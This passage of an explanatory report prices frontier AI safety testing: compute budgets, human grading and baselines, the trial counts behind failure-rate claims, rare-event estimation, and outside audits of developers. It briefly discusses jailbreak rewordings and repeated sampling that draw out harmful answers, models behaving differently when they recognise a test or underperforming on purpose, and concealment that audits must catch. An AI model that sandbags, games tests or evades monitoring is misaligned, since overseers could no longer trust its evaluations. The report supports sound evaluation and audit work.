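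The same number of tokens can produce different scores, depending on how they are used. McFadyen and colleagues calculated that dividing a fixed number of tokens among ten short attempts, instead of using them all on one long attempt, would raise the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63 to 65 percent on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, and 9 points when it didn't. A hacker often gets this kind of feedback automatically, because an attack either works or fails, but someone asking open-ended scientific questions usually doesn't.

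The price of running an evaluation depends on the model, the token limit, the number of attempts and the feedback the model receives. The evaluator has to choose these settings based on whose behaviour the test is meant to represent. A low token limit may be enough to find out what a casual user could do with a model, but it gives poor evidence of what a criminal group or a government with money to spend could do.

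### Unsolved mathematics at $300 a problem

Epoch AI published results for FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, at both a fixed budget and much higher spending. The set contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

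Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, compared with two in the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The average cost per solution therefore rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000.

The successful attempts at the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, all above the benchmark's $300 limit. Repetition also helped, because Astra solved two of the three problems only once in three attempts each. But spending more did not guarantee success, as all 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems failed. Epoch changed the agent's set-up as well as the budget, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the budget alone.

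Even the $20,000 figure is a doubtful measure of what Epoch spent. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used the prices for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those turned out to be about half of Astra's, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. If all 65 failed attempts fell in that range, the run cost about $37,000. Epoch later corrected the score by excluding a problem that Astra had solved for $405, above the limit, but it couldn't correct for Astra having paced its work using the wrong balance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns more generally that reported or sampled costs may not match the cost of running an agent on a full benchmark.

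Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Some of that progress may be due to a better model and some to heavier spending. Either way, two solved problems out of 68 was a poor guide to what a well-funded developer would achieve within two months.

FrontierMath Erdős measures capability, not safety. A proof about graph colouring is not dangerous, and a high score is no evidence about whether a model would refuse a dangerous request or follow its operator's rules. But the same budgeting problem applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, which also measure whether a model can do something at all. The EU Code describes an attacker with up to €1 million to spend, who could pay for all of Epoch's attempts several times over.

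### Cheaper tokens and more expensive runs

A planner who waits for prices to fall may still pay more to evaluate the best-scoring model. Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of three to eighteen per year.

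Both can be true because the best new models use many more tokens and often cost more per token as well. In the paper's example, the price of computation falls to a tenth, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the run costs ten times as much. Suppose a test costs $1,000 to run on today's best model. If both trends continued for a year, some model would match today's score for $100 to $200, while the same test on the best model at that time would cost $3,000 to $18,000. A company choosing a cheap model for routine work benefits from the first trend, but a safety tester mostly faces the higher costs of the second, because the newest model's abilities are still unknown.

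These rates are rough. For SWE-bench Verified, the estimated fall in price rests on 13 data points and is so uncertain that there may have been no fall. Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to track the price per completed task from April 2025, but its estimates range from large falls to large rises. The main problem was that its counts of tokens per task all came from July and August 2026, and it had to apply them to earlier months.

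Evaluators can save money by running less of the test. *EarlyEval* describes a method that predicts whether an agent will succeed and stops the run early, with little effect on success rates or rankings across three benchmarks. For a leaderboard, the savings are worth a small loss of accuracy. Stopping early is riskier in a safety test, where the most important result may be a model's first success at a very hard task, many millions of tokens into the attempt. A method that learned from weaker agents might well stop that run before the model succeeds.

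Falling prices also change what a test needs to cover. AISI points out that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford large token budgets. An attack that only a rich organisation can afford this year may be affordable to many others next year, even if nobody releases a better model.

### The work that people do

Compute figures leave out most of the human work, some of which costs more than the computation. Abbas and colleagues maintain a public collection of more than 70 evaluations and organise volunteers into five-week groups to rebuild published tests for it. At IFP's loaded cost of about $351,000 a year, five weeks of one engineer's time would cost about $34,000. That could be too high for one test, since volunteers may work only part-time, but it doesn't include the work of the researchers who designed the test. Contributors who can't afford to check their version on the full set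 of tasks run a random sample, with a suggested maximum of $100 or 10 to 20 percent of the data.

Materials can cost more than labour. In July 2026, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) about a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had made public. To do this responsibly, he said, his team would need to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of ten would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone had tested a model. The set might not stay useful for long, because a flaw loses its value for the test once its details are public.

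Grading is cheap when a computer can do it. Software checks every proof in FrontierMath Erdős, so grading another model costs almost nothing. First Proof, another mathematics project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, accepts proofs in ordinary language and needed 30 expert referees to review 39 of them. Two or three referees reviewed each proof, for a total of 78 to 117 reviews, and the organisers would have to repeat the work for every new system. Many safety questions also need expert graders, because no program can reliably judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

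Somebody also has to read the transcripts. Abbas and colleagues review them by hand to find out whether a model failed because a tool was broken, or passed by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. AISI's capture-the-flag set produces 355 transcripts per model. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each (an invented figure), this would take about 178 hours and cost roughly $35,000 at IFP's rate, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. That is about twice the maximum compute bill of $17,750 in the earlier example. Reading only a sample would cost less but could miss an attempt in which something went wrong.

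A human baseline measures how well people do the same tasks, or how long they take. Without one, an evaluator can't tell whether a score of 60 percent is alarming or ordinary, and can't calculate a time horizon. The cost is the number of people multiplied by the hours each person works and their hourly pay. If five security experts each spent 20 hours on The Last Ones at $100 an hour, the baseline for that one task would cost $10,000. The 20 hours comes from AISI, and the other numbers are invented. Evaluators can reuse a baseline for later models, so it is closer to a one-off cost than transcript reading is.

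Laboratory trials are much larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week, in-person study of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Each participant first had four hours of training in using large language models, 612 hours in total. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble a method for making genetically altered viruses or other organisms.

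If all 153 participants in the trial spent 20 hours a week in the laboratory for eight weeks at $25 an hour, their pay would come to $612,000. The hours and hourly pay are invented for illustration, and the total leaves out the laboratory, the materials and the staff who ran the study. On these assumptions, participants' pay alone would be more than a tenth of what IFP allows for a year of compute at the US centre. The delay is also a problem, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so developers had months to release newer models.

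### Less time with each model

Even testers with enough money may not get enough access to a model to evaluate it. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also said that larger tests were becoming too expensive to build and run. Several testing teams often had to share one rate-limited connection to the model, and they quickly reached the limit. These accounts come from people whose work depends on access, and Axios gives no figures for how common the problem is. They are consistent with Charnock and colleagues' finding that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

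AISI's capture-the-flag tests could need up to 17.75 billion tokens at the 50-million limit. With a cap of 500,000 tokens a minute (an invented figure), using them all would take almost 25 days, and a tester with one week could use little more than a quarter of them. Attempts can take days even without a cap. Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős problems took between 5 and 84 hours, so a team that found a fault in its set-up after three days might have time for only one more try.

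Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks result from the arrangement being voluntary. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test an unreleased model, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A larger testing budget would pay for more compute and staff, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to give testers the model earlier.

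## The number of tests needed to support a safety claim

Here, a trial is one attempt at a task that a grader can score as a failure or not. Five or ten trials can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but showing that it almost never does so takes far more. An evidence-based estimate starts from the minimum number of trials needed, which can be found with a short calculation.

### From clean trials to a failure rate

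Suppose that every trial has the same chance of failure, p, and that no trial affects another. One trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A risky model can get through a short test by luck, so the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n*

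If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A model with a higher failure rate would very probably have failed at least once. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. The bound does not mean there is a 95% chance that the model is safe, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

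The table applies the rule at an invented price of $2 a trial.

| Claim: the model fails less often than | Clean trials needed | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | $6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | $6 billion |

Supporting a claim of a failure rate ten times lower costs ten times as much. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% adds only about half to the cost, so the budget depends much more on the claimed failure rate than on the confidence level.

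These are minimum costs because they assume that the model never fails during the test. A model that fails once in 2,000 attempts, half the rate that the one-in-1,000 claim allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. After one failure, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim, and after two failures, about 6,300.

*CORE-RL* (2026) recommends adding trials in stages and stopping if the claim no longer looks achievable. The tester has to account for these repeated checks in the calculation, because otherwise they could keep adding trials until a lucky run produced a pass. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses a statistical bound that stays valid no matter when the tester stops, though it requires modestly more trials.

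### RAND's calculation for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the same formula to calculate how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

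The same approach is practical for more common harms. Drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough, which the fleet could drive in two months.

| Claim about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Measured to within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
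| 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | about 500 years |

The last claim takes 40 times as many miles as the first, even though both use 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic, partly because they treat the human death rate as exactly known and unchanging. They conclude that test-driving alone can't show the cars are safe enough, and recommend adding simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators can revise as evidence comes in.

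The number of tests needed in AI testing also depends on how the claim is worded. A developer needs 299 trials without a failure to claim that a model fails less than once in 100 attempts. It needs more to claim that a new model fails half as often as an old one that failed once in 100. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires 3,679 prompts for each model. At $2 per trial or prompt, testing costs about $600 for the first claim and about $14,700 across both models for the second.

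### Similar prompts count for less

Testers usually vary the wording of a smaller set of scenarios, or run the same task many times, rather than write 3,000 unrelated prompts. These trials tend to pass or fail together, so each adds less information than an unrelated trial would. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of five attempts by AI agents at the same booking task, which succeed or fail together because most of the difficulty lies in the task.

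The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which similarity inflates the number of trials needed:

*design effect = 1 + (variants per scenario − 1) × correlation between variants*

With 100 variants per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Supporting the one-in-1,000 claim then takes about 32,700 clean trials and costs $65,400, while supporting the one-in-a-million claim costs about $65 million.

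Measured correlations are often higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of about 0.26, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, the correlation was about 0.9 among roughly 45 variants of each rule, so the whole test was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions.

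Adding variants of a scenario eventually stops helping. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a group of repeats can never be worth more independent trials than 1 divided by their correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, one scenario is worth at most ten trials, however many variants the tester runs. The cheapest design therefore depends on what a new scenario costs to write. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and a cost of $50 per scenario, which is also invented.

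| Variants per scenario | Scenarios | Trials | Total cost of the one-in-1,000 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | $156,000 |
| 10 | 570 | 5,700 | $39,900 |
| 100 | 327 | 32,700 | $81,750 |

The design with the fewest trials is the most expensive here, because someone has to write 3,000 scenarios.

These calculations require a figure for the correlation, which a test with no failures can't provide because it doesn't show whether failures cluster. The tester has to take the figure from elsewhere, and the correlation in average scores may be a poor estimate of the correlation in rare failures. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports a document experiment in which the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. The formula is also an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence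 directly where it is large.

### When the test differs from real use

More trials can reduce the role of luck, but they can't make up for testing the wrong prompts. Testers can use a clean result on one set of prompts to limit their estimate of failures on others only if they have some reason to think the model behaves similarly on both. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts could still resemble what attackers type, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

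Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how often a model answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, then estimated how often other models would answer harmfully. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure rate of about one in a million, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a rate of about one in five. A tester could spend $6 million testing the original question and learn almost nothing about how the model responds to that rewording.

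Attackers look for wording that makes a model fail, and they can also repeat a request. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Angell and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced only its most likely response, and to 74% at least once when it produced 10,000 sampled responses to each request.

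A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Running more tests then gives a more precise measurement of how the model behaves in tests, but the tester wants to know how it behaves outside them.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's July 2026 paper uses the rule of three to derive a limit on what testing can prove on a given budget. This limit, called the "evidential ceiling", is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is risky.

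The derivation compares two possibilities. Either the model is risky and fails at rate p, or it is acceptable and fails at a fraction r of that rate. If n independent trials all come out clean, the relative likelihood of that result is:

*L = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^n*

By Bayes' rule, the tester multiplies the earlier odds that the model is risky by L, the probability of the test result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A small L is strong reassurance, while an L near 1 barely changes the odds. Suppose a risky model fails once in 1,000 attempts and an acceptable one fails once in 2,000. If the model doesn't fail on any of AdvBench's 520 prompts, L is 0.77. A tester who first thought the model was 50% likely to be risky should still think it is about 43% likely.

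No other result of the same test could be more reassuring than a clean run, so this value of L is the ceiling. For rare failures, the formula rearranges to give the number of trials needed to reach a chosen L:

*n ≈ −ln(L) ÷ [p × (1 − r)]*

If the tester can afford at most N trials, the same equation gives the lowest harm rate that the test can address:

*lowest p ≈ −ln(L) ÷ [N × (1 − r)]*

Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 trials are feasible and sets both r and L to one half. With those values, if a harm's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would fail to halve the odds that the model is risky. Kaur doesn't claim that the rates of chemical or biological misuse are that low, because nobody has measured them well.

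One of the paper's examples shows how to choose L. A regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. It should approve release only when those odds fall to 1 to 100, so L must be 0.01. The costs below again assume $2 a trial.

| Failure rate of a risky model | Clean trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
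| 1 in 100 | 915 | $1,830 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | $18,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | $184,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 921,028 | $1.8 million |

These numbers are about three times those from the rule of three. Part of the difference comes from assuming that even an acceptable model sometimes fails; if it never did, half as many trials would be enough. The rest comes from using a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05. The number of trials also depends on the starting odds. At the one-in-1,000 rate, a regulator who initially thought the model ten times more likely to be acceptable than risky would need 4,602 clean trials instead of 9,204.

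The limit of 100,000 trials is the weakest part of the argument, because feasibility depends on the price of each trial. At $2 each, 100,000 trials cost $200,000, a small part of the $5.7 million that IFP budgets for the US centre's compute. At the $300 that Epoch allowed for one attempt at an Erdős problem, they would cost $30 million. The limit is a serious obstacle for long agent tasks but much less of one for short questions that software can grade.

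Kaur, the paper's only author, works at APIsec Research Labs and calls the mathematics elementary. The harm rates are assumptions, and the boundary depends on the trials being roughly independent. The boundary is mainly useful for planning, because a developer can work out what a clean result would prove before paying for the test.

### Where adaptive red-teaming fits

When an expert adjusts each attack in response to the previous one, the attacks aren't independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if the expert sends 100 prompts. A second trial requires a different operator or random seed, with no information carried over from the first.

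Such a campaign can still be very good evidence. Suppose it would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, as in an illustration in the paper. If it fails, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine. For a one-in-1,000 harm, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to lower the odds as much, which would cost $8,800. That would buy about 45 hours of an expert's time at IFP's staff rate, so the campaign is cheaper if it takes an expert less than about a week.

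But a high success rate against risky models does not by itself make a failed campaign strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failed campaign in the first example. To estimate the first percentage, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. The second is harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable. A budget that covers only the expert's hours leaves out this work, which testers need to judge how much a failed attack should reassure them.

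### Getting by with fewer trials

Several methods try to estimate how likely rare failures are without waiting for them to happen at their natural rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, extrapolates from a small sample of queries. The researchers estimate how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, including queries that haven't yet produced it. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest queries to show how the highest risk grows with the number of queries, and extend the line to larger numbers.

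Forecasts of the risk from the riskiest of 90,000 queries, made using only 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Across wider tests of this kind, the forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Some error is unavoidable because the forecast depends on which ten queries happen to be riskiest in the sample.

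The savings can be smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation with access to the model's probabilities. A broader test has to sample many answers to each query. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 per query for this kind of test, so 900 queries would take at least 90,000 answers, as many as asking 90,000 queries once each. They also assume that later users ask the same kinds of questions and don't adapt to the model, and they never extrapolate beyond a thousandfold increase in scale.

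Importance sampling deliberately makes a failure more common, then corrects for this when estimating its rate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

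Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model to make the rare event more likely. For events rarer than one in 10 million, they report an average efficiency gain of more than 800 times, after accounting for training. At $2 a trial, ruling out a rate of one in 10 million by ordinary testing costs about $60 million, and an 800-fold saving would reduce that to $75,000. Nobody has shown the saving applies to a frontier model. The 800-fold result comes from simple events, chosen because the researchers could check their true probabilities, and the largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the error for these events could still reach a factor of about 16.

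Both methods work on one fixed prompt at a time and need access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outside testers of commercial models rarely have this access. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by taking more samples from unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, but it also requires reading the model's internal activity.

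Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods sometimes return zero for events that do happen, or are consistently biased. A failed estimate can therefore make a model look safer than it is. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of generating examples of rare behaviour and found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by ordinary sampling and training a model on them. For very rare behaviour, collecting those examples is the expensive part.

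Testers can also divide a long task into steps and start the agent at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four steps, each tested ten times without a success. They want to show, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. The 40 failed tests support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The calculation leaves out the cost of preparing the starting points. It also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests, which the tests don't check.

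A targeted search for a prompt that makes a model fail can disprove a claim that the model never does something. But as Jones and colleagues note, the search may find a failure too rare to matter in practice, or miss a common one by looking in the wrong place.

### What a trial count can price

A developer can estimate the cost of testing from the number of trials if it can define the failure, sample realistic prompts and grade the answers cheaply. For example, it could test how often a customer-service model reveals another customer's address. The budget should cover every claim the developer wants to make. Suppose it wants to show that each of 20 kinds of harm occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 trials, with 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold. A standard correction for making several claims at once raises the requirement from 3,000 to about 6,000 trials without a failure for each harm.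 The total is 120,000 trials, or $240,000 at $2 each, before adding any trials to compensate for similar prompts. The developer would have to pay again for a new model unless it could show that the old results still applied.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much the model is used. At a billion queries a day, a rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon. Showing by testing alone that the model fails at most once a year at that volume would take about 1.1 trillion trials without a failure. At $2 each, those trials would cost $2.2 trillion, more than any developer could afford.

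Restricting what the system can do may be cheaper than running more tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that testers need only a hundredth as many trials if a mathematical proof rules out failure for 99% of a program's inputs, weighted by how often they occur. Nobody can prove much about a large language model's answers, but engineers can sometimes prove that the software around it will block a particular action, such as deleting a database.

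A planner can't use the formula to estimate the cost of finding harms that nobody has thought to test for, or of checking whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The planner has to budget for these investigations directly, including experts' time and access to the model's internals, without a formula for when to stop.

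## The price of an outside audit of an AI developer

Testing a model can't show whether its developer is running a riskier one in private, or whether staff follow the company's safety policy. Someone has to look inside the company to find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts do this with access to non-public information, much as accountants audit a company's books. These auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices with the relevant standards. The paper also gives a rough estimate of what the work would cost.

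### Four levels of assurance

The price of an outside audit depends on how sure the auditor needs to be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each giving more confidence in the auditor's conclusions than the one below.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
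| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
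| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that the designers of the checks had never thought of |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor trusts the developer. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

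An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment. An AAL-4 audit has to work even against a company with the money and motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggest that the US and China might need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-1 audits already exist, and the paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first. When the paper appeared in January 2026, nobody could yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. It estimated that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

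### What the prices buy

Brundage and colleagues "loosely estimate", "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost about $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. They don't show how they arrived at these figures, and give no list of tasks, staffing plan or past invoice. The co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and other evaluators, so some of them probably know what short engagements cost, but there were no past AAL-3 or AAL-4 audits to learn from. Some co-authors also work for organisations that could be hired as auditors.

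Dividing the prices by IFP's loaded cost of about $351,000 a year shows how much staff time they could buy.

| Level | Estimated price | Staff time, if the price covers nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 per audit | 0.9 to 1.7 people for a year |
| AAL-2 | $1 million per audit, the lowest figure given | 2.8 people for a year |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 | $3 million a year, as an example of "several million" | 8.5 people |

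The fee for the cheapest AAL-1 audit would pay for about seven people for six weeks, and a $1 million fee for an AAL-2 audit would pay for fewer than six people for six months. In those six months, the AAL-2 team would have to repeat some of the developer's tests, attack its systems, look for models that deliberately underperform when tested, read internal records and interview staff in several departments.

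The real teams would probably be smaller, because IFP's figure is based on federal pay and private auditors compete with AI companies for the same people. The price may also have to cover computing and test materials. At the invented prices used earlier, running AISI's capture-the-flag tasks on one model and reading the transcripts would cost up to $53,000, more than a sixth of the lowest AAL-1 price. In a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, participants' pay could use up an entire AAL-1 budget. At these audit prices, auditors would have to rely heavily on tests that others had already paid to build.

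An AAL-1 audit examines one system, while an AAL-2 audit covers the company's wider practices. Auditing four new systems a year at AAL-1 would cost a developer $1.2 million to $2.4 million, more than the lowest price for an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues note that higher levels also take more of the developer's staff time, but they don't estimate the cost of that time.

### Why more confidence costs so much more

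A developer can switch off a safety filter the day after the auditors leave. To rule this out, the auditors have to stay or leave behind monitoring that alerts them to changes. At IFP's rate, six auditors cost about $351,000 for two months and $2.1 million for a full year, even if the longer audit goes no deeper.

An AAL-3 auditor also has to establish that the company has shown them everything, whereas an AAL-2 auditor can examine a sample of systems and assume that the rest are similar. Checking whether any systems are missing from the list involves accounting for how the company used its computing power. Some of the most serious events leave very little trace. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

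At AAL-4, several teams check the company independently. Suppose a team of six has a 50 percent chance of discovering a secret training run, and the other teams are equally good and make unrelated mistakes.

| Teams | Annual staff cost | Chance that at least one finds the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.1 million | 50% |
| 2 | $4.2 million | 75% |
| 3 | $6.3 million | 88% |
| 4 | $8.4 million | 94% |

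The fourth team costs as much as the second but adds only 6 percentage points, compared with 25. If every team relied on the same falsified log, the extra teams would add nothing, so AAL-4 also includes technical checks on the hardware and the logs, such as taking apart sample chips to look for tampering.

Much of this technology isn't ready. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a method of testing a model that lets both sides keep their secrets, but only on small systems that no customer uses. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for further research, and it isn't clear whether their price estimates include any of that cost. Three teams of six would cost $6.3 million a year before any hardware checks, so "several million" looks low for AAL-4.

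Automation could eventually make audits cheaper, and auditors could spread the cost of new tools over many clients. But Brundage and colleagues expect that as the risks grow, auditors may need to use more computing power, which could offset the savings.

A more expensive audit may also give less confidence than the levels suggest. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and a co-author of the paper, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening an evaluation from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting systems, introduces many more sources of variation in the result. Auditors of an entire company have to widen their evaluations in this way.

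### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and it takes effect in stages, with audits starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. KPMG thinks that only a few companies may qualify now, but that the number could grow quickly by 2030.

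The Act contains no estimate of an audit's cost, and Illinois doesn't appear to have published one. The prices in *Frontier AI Auditing* are a loose guide at best, because the law requires a different kind of audit. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but doesn't explicitly require the developer to provide models for new tests. An audit that consisted mainly of reading documents and interviewing staff could cost less than AAL-1, while one that repeated the developer's tests would be closer to AAL-2.

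The cost of an audit also depends on what the developer has promised. The law requires each developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and an auditor has more to check if the framework makes many specific commitments. A developer with a vague framework could get a cheaper audit, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

Even a $1 million audit would cost a covered company at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. The penalty for skipping an audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If an audit cost more than $1 million, a company could save money by skipping the first one, leaving aside the damage to its reputation.

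The auditor's fee is only part of the expense. Large developers must also pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley, which sells advice on such audits, tells developers to start preparing well before the first one and warns that regulators or opponents in court could use the findings as evidence. The law may add less cost for the companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, because they pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

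### Evaluators inside the companies

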